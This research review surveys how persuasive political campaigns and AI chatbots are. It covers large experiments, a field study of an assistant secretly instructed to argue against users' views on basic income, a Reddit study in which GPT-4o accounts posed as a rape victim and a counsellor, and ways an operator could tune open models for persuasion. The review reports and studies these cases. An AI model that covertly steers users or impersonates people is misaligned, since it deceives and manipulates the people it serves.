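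Voters might stay with their party whatever they learn about the candidates. Or they might be willing to change their minds but seldom hear anything new, because the news has already told them most of what a campaign could say. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tried to separate these explanations using four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages during the 2020 presidential race. Voters knew more about Trump, who was already president, than about Biden. Information about Biden was more persuasive, which supports the second explanation. A propagandist might therefore be able to persuade some voters by telling them something they haven't heard, which would be hard to do if they were blindly loyal.

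**Competing messages.** Competition between campaigns weakens an extra message mainly because, late in a campaign, voters have already heard the main arguments on each side. This is true of both the treatment and control groups in a randomised experiment, so hearing one of those arguments again changes little. People often say instead that the two sides cancel out, with each winning back the votes it lost to the other's advertisements. This may happen in elections, but it can't explain why experiments find so little, because the opposing campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group and can't aim its replies at them alone. A covert message that repeated what was already in the news would also change little, even if nobody answered it.

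**Distrust of the source** is a barrier that a covert operator would especially like to remove, but there is little evidence that it explains much of the weakness of domestic campaigns. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements from outside groups worked no better than those from the candidates. Working America's canvassers told voters that they belonged to no party or campaign, but this didn't help them in 2016. In 2020 the organisation tested promoted news stories, which advertisers like because the message comes from a news outlet. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it found these stories about as effective as ordinary advertisements, though they did better among its own union members. None of these cases involved a source that the audience actively dislikes, such as a hostile government, and a disguise could help more there.

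### Decay and repetition

The early successes in general elections faded before anyone voted. Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomise its television advertising many months before the election. The ads raised support by 5.4 points, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio in 2016, conversations that began in late August raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but none of that gain remained by election day. Kalla and Broockman found that in both cases the same approach had no detectable effect when the campaign tried it again closer to the vote, so a campaign can't avoid decay just by waiting until the last moment. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) argues that experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve, because many take place before voters' party loyalties are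 fully active.

Opinions on policy can stay changed for longer. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people short articles or clips in the style of Fox News or MSNBC and surveyed them again later. They chose issues on which politicians within each party disagreed. People who watched an MSNBC clip about large technology companies wanted to break up, on average, 0.49 more of nine listed companies than people who watched a cooking video. A week later the difference was 0.23. A Fox article against legalising marijuana moved views by 0.14 SD, and the effect was still present two weeks later. But the effect of the Fox articles about technology companies almost vanished within a week.

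Repetition could make up for decay if each exposure added to the effect of the last. Baum and colleagues tried to test this by giving some people a partisan article in each of two weeks and others only in the second. They found no reliable evidence that two articles had more effect than one, but each combination of articles had at most 148 people. For Fox, the interval for the effect of two articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, which is consistent with almost any amount of accumulation. Baum and colleagues calculated that a good test would need an unrealistic number of participants. In earlier experiments they review, a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing.

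The advertising studies give mixed, indirect evidence on whether small effects add up. Coppock and colleagues found that an extra advertisement worked about as well in battleground states, where people see many more of them, as elsewhere. If each new advertisement keeps its small effect, hundreds could have a large effect together. But Acronym's campaign delivered hundreds, and its effects on turnout were still well under a percentage point. This makes a large cumulative effect on turnout unlikely, but leaves the question open for vote choice.

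### Where campaigns do persuade people

Campaigns persuade more people when those people know little about the choice and have no party label to guide them. This is probably why the average effect is about 3 points on ballot measures but almost zero for late contact in general elections. The same pattern may hold abroad. Allcott and colleagues calculate that Facebook advertisements about incumbents' performance in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections produced 23 votes per 1,000 impressions, compared with 0.35 in their study. The Mexican figure has a standard error of 14, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

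New information can sometimes change votes even late in a partisan race. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them hadn't realised that the Republican senator did not consistently agree with them. The letter changed that belief and moved vote choice by 3.9 points. The group needed an issue that people cared about, a senator whose position on it was unpopular in the state, and a list of voters who would mind. Most voters don't answer surveys, so few campaigns could compile such a list.

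It can be hard to predict who will respond to a message. The North Carolina leaflets attacked the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. They raised support for his opponent among Black voters and lowered it among white voters. Working America had not expected this and changed its targeting only after seeing the experiment's results. Kalla and Broockman warn that the few late successes they found, including these two, could be flukes.

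An obscure referendum or a little-known candidate would therefore be a more promising target for a covert operator than a presidential election. But fewer people pay attention to such contests, so a more persuasive message may have a smaller audience.

### What better writing could change

A stronger headline might raise Acronym's click rate from 1% to 2%, but it wouldn't reach the 40% of voters whom Facebook couldn't match to an account. Better writing also can't remove the party label from a ballot or make voters forget what they have already heard. It might give a particular voter a new fact, as the Oregon letter did, but the writer first has to know what that voter believes. A chatbot, unlike a letter, can find this out by asking.

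A good writer can also write like a local, which helps a foreign operator hide. The domestic studies suggest that sounding local would not by itself make the message much more persuasive. A message's effect also fades, but when text takes little effort to produce, an operator can easily send something new every week. That helps if the operator can reach the same people again and they haven't already heard enough to settle their choice.

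The remaining possibility is that better content is more convincing. Suppose that advertisements' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as Coppock and colleagues estimate, and that a campaign can measure each one perfectly. The best of ten advertisements would then beat the average by about 3 points, and the best of a hundred by about 5, among people who had just watched them. AI makes it easy to write a hundred versions, but the campaign still has to find the best one. In a simple comparison, measuring an advertisement's effect on vote choice to within 2 points takes several thousand viewers, though fewer if people are asked their views beforehand.

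Real campaigns already test their advertisements to find the most persuasive ones. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) analysed a complete archive of 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on the testing platform Swayable, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but politically useful amounts, and it was hard to predict which ones would work. Testing mainly helped campaigns that could afford to show the winning advertisements to many people.

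## How persuasive is AI when someone is paying attention?

Early experiments on AI persuasion gave people a short text to read. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write propaganda of under 200 words, which shifted readers' stated views. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found similar shifts among 4,829 participants, even on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban. But a propagandist who already employs writers gains persuasive power only if AI writes more persuasively than those writers do.

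Taken together, early studies found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two, including one on propaganda, with 17,422 participants in all. The average difference was 0.02 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On an issue where answers have an SD of 25 points, that is half a point.

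That average is a poor guide to current AI. Seven of its twelve comparisons used one-off messages, and GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote five of those. The results also varied more than chance would explain, so AI may have done well in some settings and badly in others. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Most of the important experiments since then have used conversations with newer models, and in the most demanding of them, AI beat every kind of human persuader it faced.

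### Conversations about 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 AI models and 707 political statements. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers compared these participants' answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

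In the average condition, the AI moved people 9.4 points along the scale. People who had started out disagreeing moved 15.2 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking with it. The message moved them 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, while conversations with the same models added another 2.9 and 3.6 points. One short text therefore had about two thirds of a conversation's effect, provided that people read it. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

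The *Science* experiments also tested several ways to make an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect (points on the 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
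| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The persuasion training that worked relied on a second AI, called a reward model. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each reply would be. In new conversations, the system wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A simpler method, training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, did not reliably make them more persuasive.

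This matters most for operators who can't rely on a commercial provider. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that adding the reward model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, increased how far it moved people from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But an operator would still need the reward model, and building one the same way would require measuring the results of tens of thousands of conversations.

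Larger models were generally more persuasive, but this pattern did not hold among the commercial models, which their developers had refined in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger. An operator who combined the best model, prompt, training and personal information could move people an estimated 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

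### Facts, true and false

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI and professional fact-checkers to count them, and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Prompts based on psychological techniques did less well. Two of them, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing on people's personal experiences), were less effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

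About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive one it replaced. In the most persuasive combination of settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

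The evidence suggests that the AI didn't persuade people by lying to them. In one condition, the researchers told a large open model to make up information. It made more false claims than it did under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models probably make false claims because they run short of good evidence when they have to produce 25 claims in a few minutes. These errors wouldn't hurt propagandists who don't care about accuracy, but they wouldn't gain much by telling the AI to lie.

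Telling a model to use facts and evidence doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people taking the AI's side from 17 to 20 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to do something, such as contact a representative, were much more persuasive. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, and an AI may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems convinced. Still, the results make it doubtful that the number of facts alone explains why AI is persuasive.

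### Elections in three countries

The advertising experiments suggested that people change their minds about policies more readily than about presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change minds about candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they had people talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, and Lin and colleagues report that the conversations shifted these ratings more than video advertisements typically do.

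They also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose AI supported the candidate with people whose AI supported the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Extra share who would vote for them (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
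| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each figure adds together the effects of two AIs arguing for opposite sides, so it overstates what one campaign would gain. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller numbers. In the United States, Harris gained 2.1 points from the AI that supported her and Trump gained 1.4 from his, while in Canada, Carney gained 5.0 and Poilievre 7.2. Coppock and colleagues found that a single advertisement in the 2016 American race moved vote choice by 0.7 points, so the AI's effect in the United States was perhaps two or three times as large.

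The American effects were much smaller than the others. This fits Broockman and Kalla's results for well-known candidates, since most American voters probably had little left to learn about Trump by 2024. AI seems to face the same obstacle as advertisements in a presidential race, although it is somewhat more persuasive.

Facts mattered here too, at least for Poilievre, whose gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5 when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation generally, so the missing evidence may not explain the whole drop. The models also made false statements despite instructions to be truthful, and according to a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), these were unevenly distributed.

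In the United States, the AI also made supporters of the candidate it argued for say they were more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most supporters had already put themselves at 100, and the effect was larger among those who hadn't. In Canada there was no clear effect overall, and in Poland the effect appeared only among Trzaskowski's supporters. These are all stated intentions, and nobody checked who went on to vote.

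About a third of the effect on voters' preferences remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the experiments. The result was similar for policy issues in the *Science* experiments, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of this shows that AI is better than a skilled person, since a good canvasser might have done just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared AI with increasingly capable human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Software matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, and participants weren't told which.

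The researchers gave the humans many advantages. They found the best laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, were paid for about eight hours of research and chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued about. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

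| Human persuaders | Their effect (points on the 0–100 scale) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance. (The lead in the last row comes from a separate comparison within the coaching study, where the AI's effect was slightly higher.) No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI.

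The experts matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds each, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. With the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

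The same handicap would apply to many covert operations. An account posing as an ordinary person can't send 300 words within a second of every message without arousing suspicion, and participants rated the slower AI as more human. For a fake persona, the better estimate is therefore the handicapped AI's effect of around 10 points, which is twice the laypeople's effect and about 3 points more than the canvassers'. If a troll farm's staff are more persuasive than laypeople but less persuasive than canvassers, AI would add 3 to 5 points to the effect of each conversation. An operator using AI could also hold far more conversations at once, if enough people were willing to talk. A chatbot that people knowingly consult for information doesn't have to slow down, so the full advantage could apply there.

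The contest's format also favored the AI, because canvassers normally talk to people and here they had to type, with copying and pasting disabled. Speech would remove much of their disadvantage. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken persuasion, conversations with GPT-4o averaged about 1,300 words in ten minutes, an ordinary speaking pace that a human can keep up with. An AI might still come up with a relevant fact faster, but it couldn't deliver five times as many words.

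Participants were bad at recognizing when persuaders made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people thought their partner had made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Falsehoods that an operation spreads through conversation may therefore go unnoticed by the other person, but the operation can't count on them to make it more persuasive.

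### Getting people to act

Many operations want people to act, so a changed survey answer is useful to them only if it leads to action. The same contest therefore tested persuasion with real money. After talking with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment, but the canvassers had the same easy task and did much worse.

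In experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

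The AI changed opinions most with one strategy and won the most signatures with another. A prompt to provide information about the issue was among the most effective at changing attitudes but came last of eight strategies for signing, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI choose among all the techniques came first, at 23.7. Across the different models and prompts, effects on attitudes showed no correlation with effects on signing. The comparison covered only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, so it could have missed a modest correlation. Even so, a ranking of AI models by how far they change opinions may be a poor guide to which would be best at getting people to act.

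Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. The committed partisans in the Russian trolls' audience were poor targets for persuasion, but this result suggests they might have been good targets for a request to sign something or attend an event. However, the experiment's participants could act within seconds of being asked. Voting or attending a protest takes more effort and usually happens days later, and Acronym's hundreds of online advertisements per person changed overall turnout very little.

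### AI against real advertisements

Showing that AI is more persuasive than political advertising requires testing both on the same issue with similar people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues did this in 2025 with older models and found no clear difference. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tried again with four newer models. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while others discussed the question with an AI. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the AI by 20.3, about one and a half times as much.

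The researchers had planned the same comparison for an argument against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They substituted the result of their earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the AI. Because the ratio between these figures depends on a result from a different experiment, it deserves less weight than the immigration result.

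In November 2025 the researchers tested more models, without a new advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people who expressed any support for the AI's position by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

The immigration result suggests that the gap between AI and advertising is smaller than people often suppose. On the same policy, with attention guaranteed, an ordinary campaign video did two thirds as well as the AI. AI looks many times more persuasive when its 9-point average on British policy issues is set against the 0.7 points that an advertisement achieved in a presidential race, but those figures come from different subjects, and the first measures points on a scale while the second measures shares of voters. The video also took much less of the viewer's time. The median conversation included 614 words from the AI,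 which would take two or three minutes to read, and participants had to write replies as well. Per minute of attention, the video may well have been more persuasive.

### Microtargeting

The idea that a campaign can target each person's psychological weak spot became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on American campaigns in 2016. AI could in principle make such targeting far more practical, because it can cheaply write a different message for every recipient.

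Personalising messages seems to add little persuasive effect so far. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and in some conditions also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the methods added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant loss of votes when the AI did not personalise its arguments, although personalisation seemed to help it mobilise Trzaskowski's supporters.

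Other studies have been more favourable. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the record as mixed. It cites work in which messages matched to people's personalities did better than generic ones, and work in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic details about the opponent. The large experiments are better evidence for the size of the average gain, because measuring a difference of half a point takes many participants.

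Targeting can help much only if different people respond to different arguments. If an argument that works on a young socialist also works fairly well on an elderly conservative, knowing which one is reading helps little. The advertising experiments found roughly this as well. A conversation also allows a good deal of tailoring without any prior data, because people say what they object to and the AI can answer them.

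These experiments don't rule out larger gains from better data. An operator with years of someone's private messages would know much more about that person than age, party and opinion on housing. Personal data can also help an operator choose whom to contact, as it did for the letter campaign in Oregon.

### From a survey to an influence operation

These effects apply only to people who took the message in. Participants had signed up for surveys and were paid, and in the contests with human experts the researchers excluded people who failed an engagement check. People in the *Science* experiments kept talking long after they had earned their fee, which is some evidence of real interest, but they had already set the time aside, unlike someone scrolling through a feed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation in a survey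 moved opinion by 0.36 SD, far more than the eight weeks of covert persuasion did.

People in a study may also report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one, which would inflate the results. That can't explain the whole effect, because some of it remained months later, when people had less reason to try to please the researchers.

People are probably harder to persuade when they know the AI is meant to persuade them, while knowing only that AI wrote the message seems to matter much less. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that AI systems can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by about half. Telling people which side the AI would take made no further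 difference. Similarly, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think the AI is politically biased. By contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that labels saying only that AI wrote a message have not been found to make it less persuasive.

According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so a covert operation that hid its purpose might do better than those results suggest. That advantage would depend on people already trusting the AI. They might trust an assistant they use every day, but they would probably be suspicious of a stranger who messaged them to argue about immigration, even without a researcher's warning.

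The limitation to text matters less for influence operations than for persuasion in general, because much of what they do is already in writing. But past operations mostly published posts for many people to see, rather than holding conversations. For such posts, the relevant figure from the *Science* experiments is the 6 or 7 points that a static message achieved among people who read it. The larger conversational effects apply only if someone keeps replying, and exchanges on social media are usually much shorter than the 14 minutes that a typical conversation with the experts or the AI lasted.

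Most of the headline effects were measured within minutes of the conversation, and they shrink considerably over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the contests over policy opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough to be chance. The extra willingness to donate had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. An operation trying to influence an election would do best to hold its conversations in the last few weeks, when competition for voters' attention is also greatest. The experiments don't show whether several conversations with the same person would have a more lasting effect.

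The experiments may also understate what AI could do. Researchers have to obtain consent and protect participants from harm, while an operator could have an AI pretend to be a fellow veteran, build a friendship over months or use stolen personal information. The models' safeguards hardly constrained them, since only one conversation in the November 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues contained a refusal to persuade. Developers have also released more capable models since the *Science* experiments, which used none newer than spring 2025, and since the contests with experts, which finished in May 2026.

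It is hard to say how much more persuasive newer models would be. In the *Science* experiments, ten times as much computation added 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add about 3. Changes in how developers refine a model can add that much without making it larger, as happened between the two versions of GPT-4o, and nobody designed those changes to win political arguments. Newer models therefore seem likely to add a few points per conversation, but a several-fold increase would be harder because the best combination of methods in 2025 already moved opponents by 26 points on a 100-point scale.

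## How much of that effect survives outside experiments?

Survey experiments guarantee an audience, because researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. An assistant that people use for recipes and spreadsheets can discuss politics only if they bring it up or if it changes the subject, which risks annoying them. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much an assistant could persuade people under those conditions in a 2026 field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

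### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot service and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. In one group, of 1,422 people, the assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. One of these, with 632 people, had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey at the end of the eight weeks.

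The design gave the hidden instruction a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. The researchers also paid users $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

| Movement towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question scale, in SDs | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
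| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The stealth effect on the three-question scale is only just statistically significant, and only because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction. The yes-or-no figures are rougher because they count a neutral answer as a vote against the payment.

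### Why the stealth effect was so small

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes many people who never discussed UBI with the assistant. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 60% of users had at least one conversation that mentioned it. After five weeks only a third of users had encountered the subject, so to increase exposure the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page.

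Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who heard the argument because of the instruction and otherwise would not have. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD. Statisticians call these people compliers and the result a complier average causal effect. Velez and colleagues couldn't simply compare everyone who heard the argument with everyone who didn't, because users who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from other users in many ways. The calculation is valid only if the instruction affected views solely through conversations containing the argument and never made anyone less likely to hear it.

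Missing half the audience therefore explains a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion. The remaining factor of five arises because people who heard the stealth argument moved much less than people in the overt conversation. One reason is that they heard less of it. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. Another is that people had time to forget it, since the survey could come weeks after the assistant's remark. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the day before the survey, the complier estimate was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomize who talked about money that day.

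A hidden instruction had a larger effect when people discussed the topic at length. In a pilot, the researchers paid users to talk with the assistant about social media. For some users, the assistant was secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health. For others, it presented both sides. The first group's views ended up 0.17 SD more favourable than the second's. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, which could be chance, after nine.

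The researchers also checked whether more exposure produced a larger effect. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings that person would give the assistant. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third moved no further than the bottom third. This is only weak evidence that repetition adds nothing, because even if every conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

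Most political subjects would give an assistant fewer openings than UBI did. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, but immigration came up in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. At that rate, the 1,422 members of the stealth group would have had about 37 conversations about abortion in total, out of 92,308 over eight weeks. Users of commercial assistants don't seem to discuss politics much more often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, though that can still be a lot of people for an assistant with many millions of users.

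Users noticed the bias a little. Compared with the control group, they rated the assistant as 0.12 SD more biased and as trying 0.13 SD harder to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. The bias was far more noticeable in the overt conversation, which users rated as 1.28 SD more biased than a conversation about an unrelated topic. An assistant that argued harder would presumably persuade more people, but more would also stop using it.

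Velez and colleagues think a stealth persuader would find ordinary conditions harder in some ways. UBI is an easy topic, and real companies don't pay people to chat. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in an election that everyone is following. But a determined company could do things the researchers did not, such as training the model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it to be, having it raise the topic more often, or feeding it slanted sources. Its users might also have known the assistant for years, whereas these participants had used it for a month and knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive information. The researchers also cancelled a planned second survey, so they did not measure how long the stealth effect lasted.

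An assistant that hasn't been told to persuade people seems to change their views even less. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that discussing a policy issue with a model moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own position. The researchers detected no effect when the same models conversed naturally, without steering.

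### A covert test on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers got a much more impressive result from AI on a real forum. They used GPT-4o to write comments for anonymous accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions for others to argue against and publicly credit the comments that change their minds. The forum's users didn't know they were arguing with an AI. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, reports that the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. In an internal OpenAI test, where contractors rated the same kind of written arguments, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile.

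The result looks strong because nobody had paid these people to read the comments, and because the AI was competing against humans with the same goal. But the forum removes the obstacle that stopped the stealth assistant, since everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments and is waiting to read them. The percentile also doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. It only ranks the AI against other commenters, many of whom may have spent just a minute or two on a reply. Some people may also credit a comment out of politeness, since doing so takes little effort.

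The test drew condemnation because the researchers experimented on people without their consent and lied to them through the accounts. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after the backlash.

Linch argues that the lies make the test more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. That seems right, but the lies also make it harder to judge how much AI adds. Some of the accounts' success may have come from invented life stories, which a human troll can also make up.

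### Chatbots and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns in the November 2026 US midterms tried conversational AI on real voters by text message. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a chatbot approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that the campaign was listening to them.

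Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies, and 170 to 340 people would stay engaged for at least an hour. Lin and colleagues found that a conversation gained a candidate about 2 percentage points among American participants. If everyone who replied were as open to persuasion as those participants, the campaign would gain about 34 votes. If only the long conversations worked, it would gain between three and seven.

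These figures measure replies, not persuasion. Some people who didn't answer may still have read the first message. The figures also lack a comparison with human volunteers, whose texts might have drawn just as few replies.

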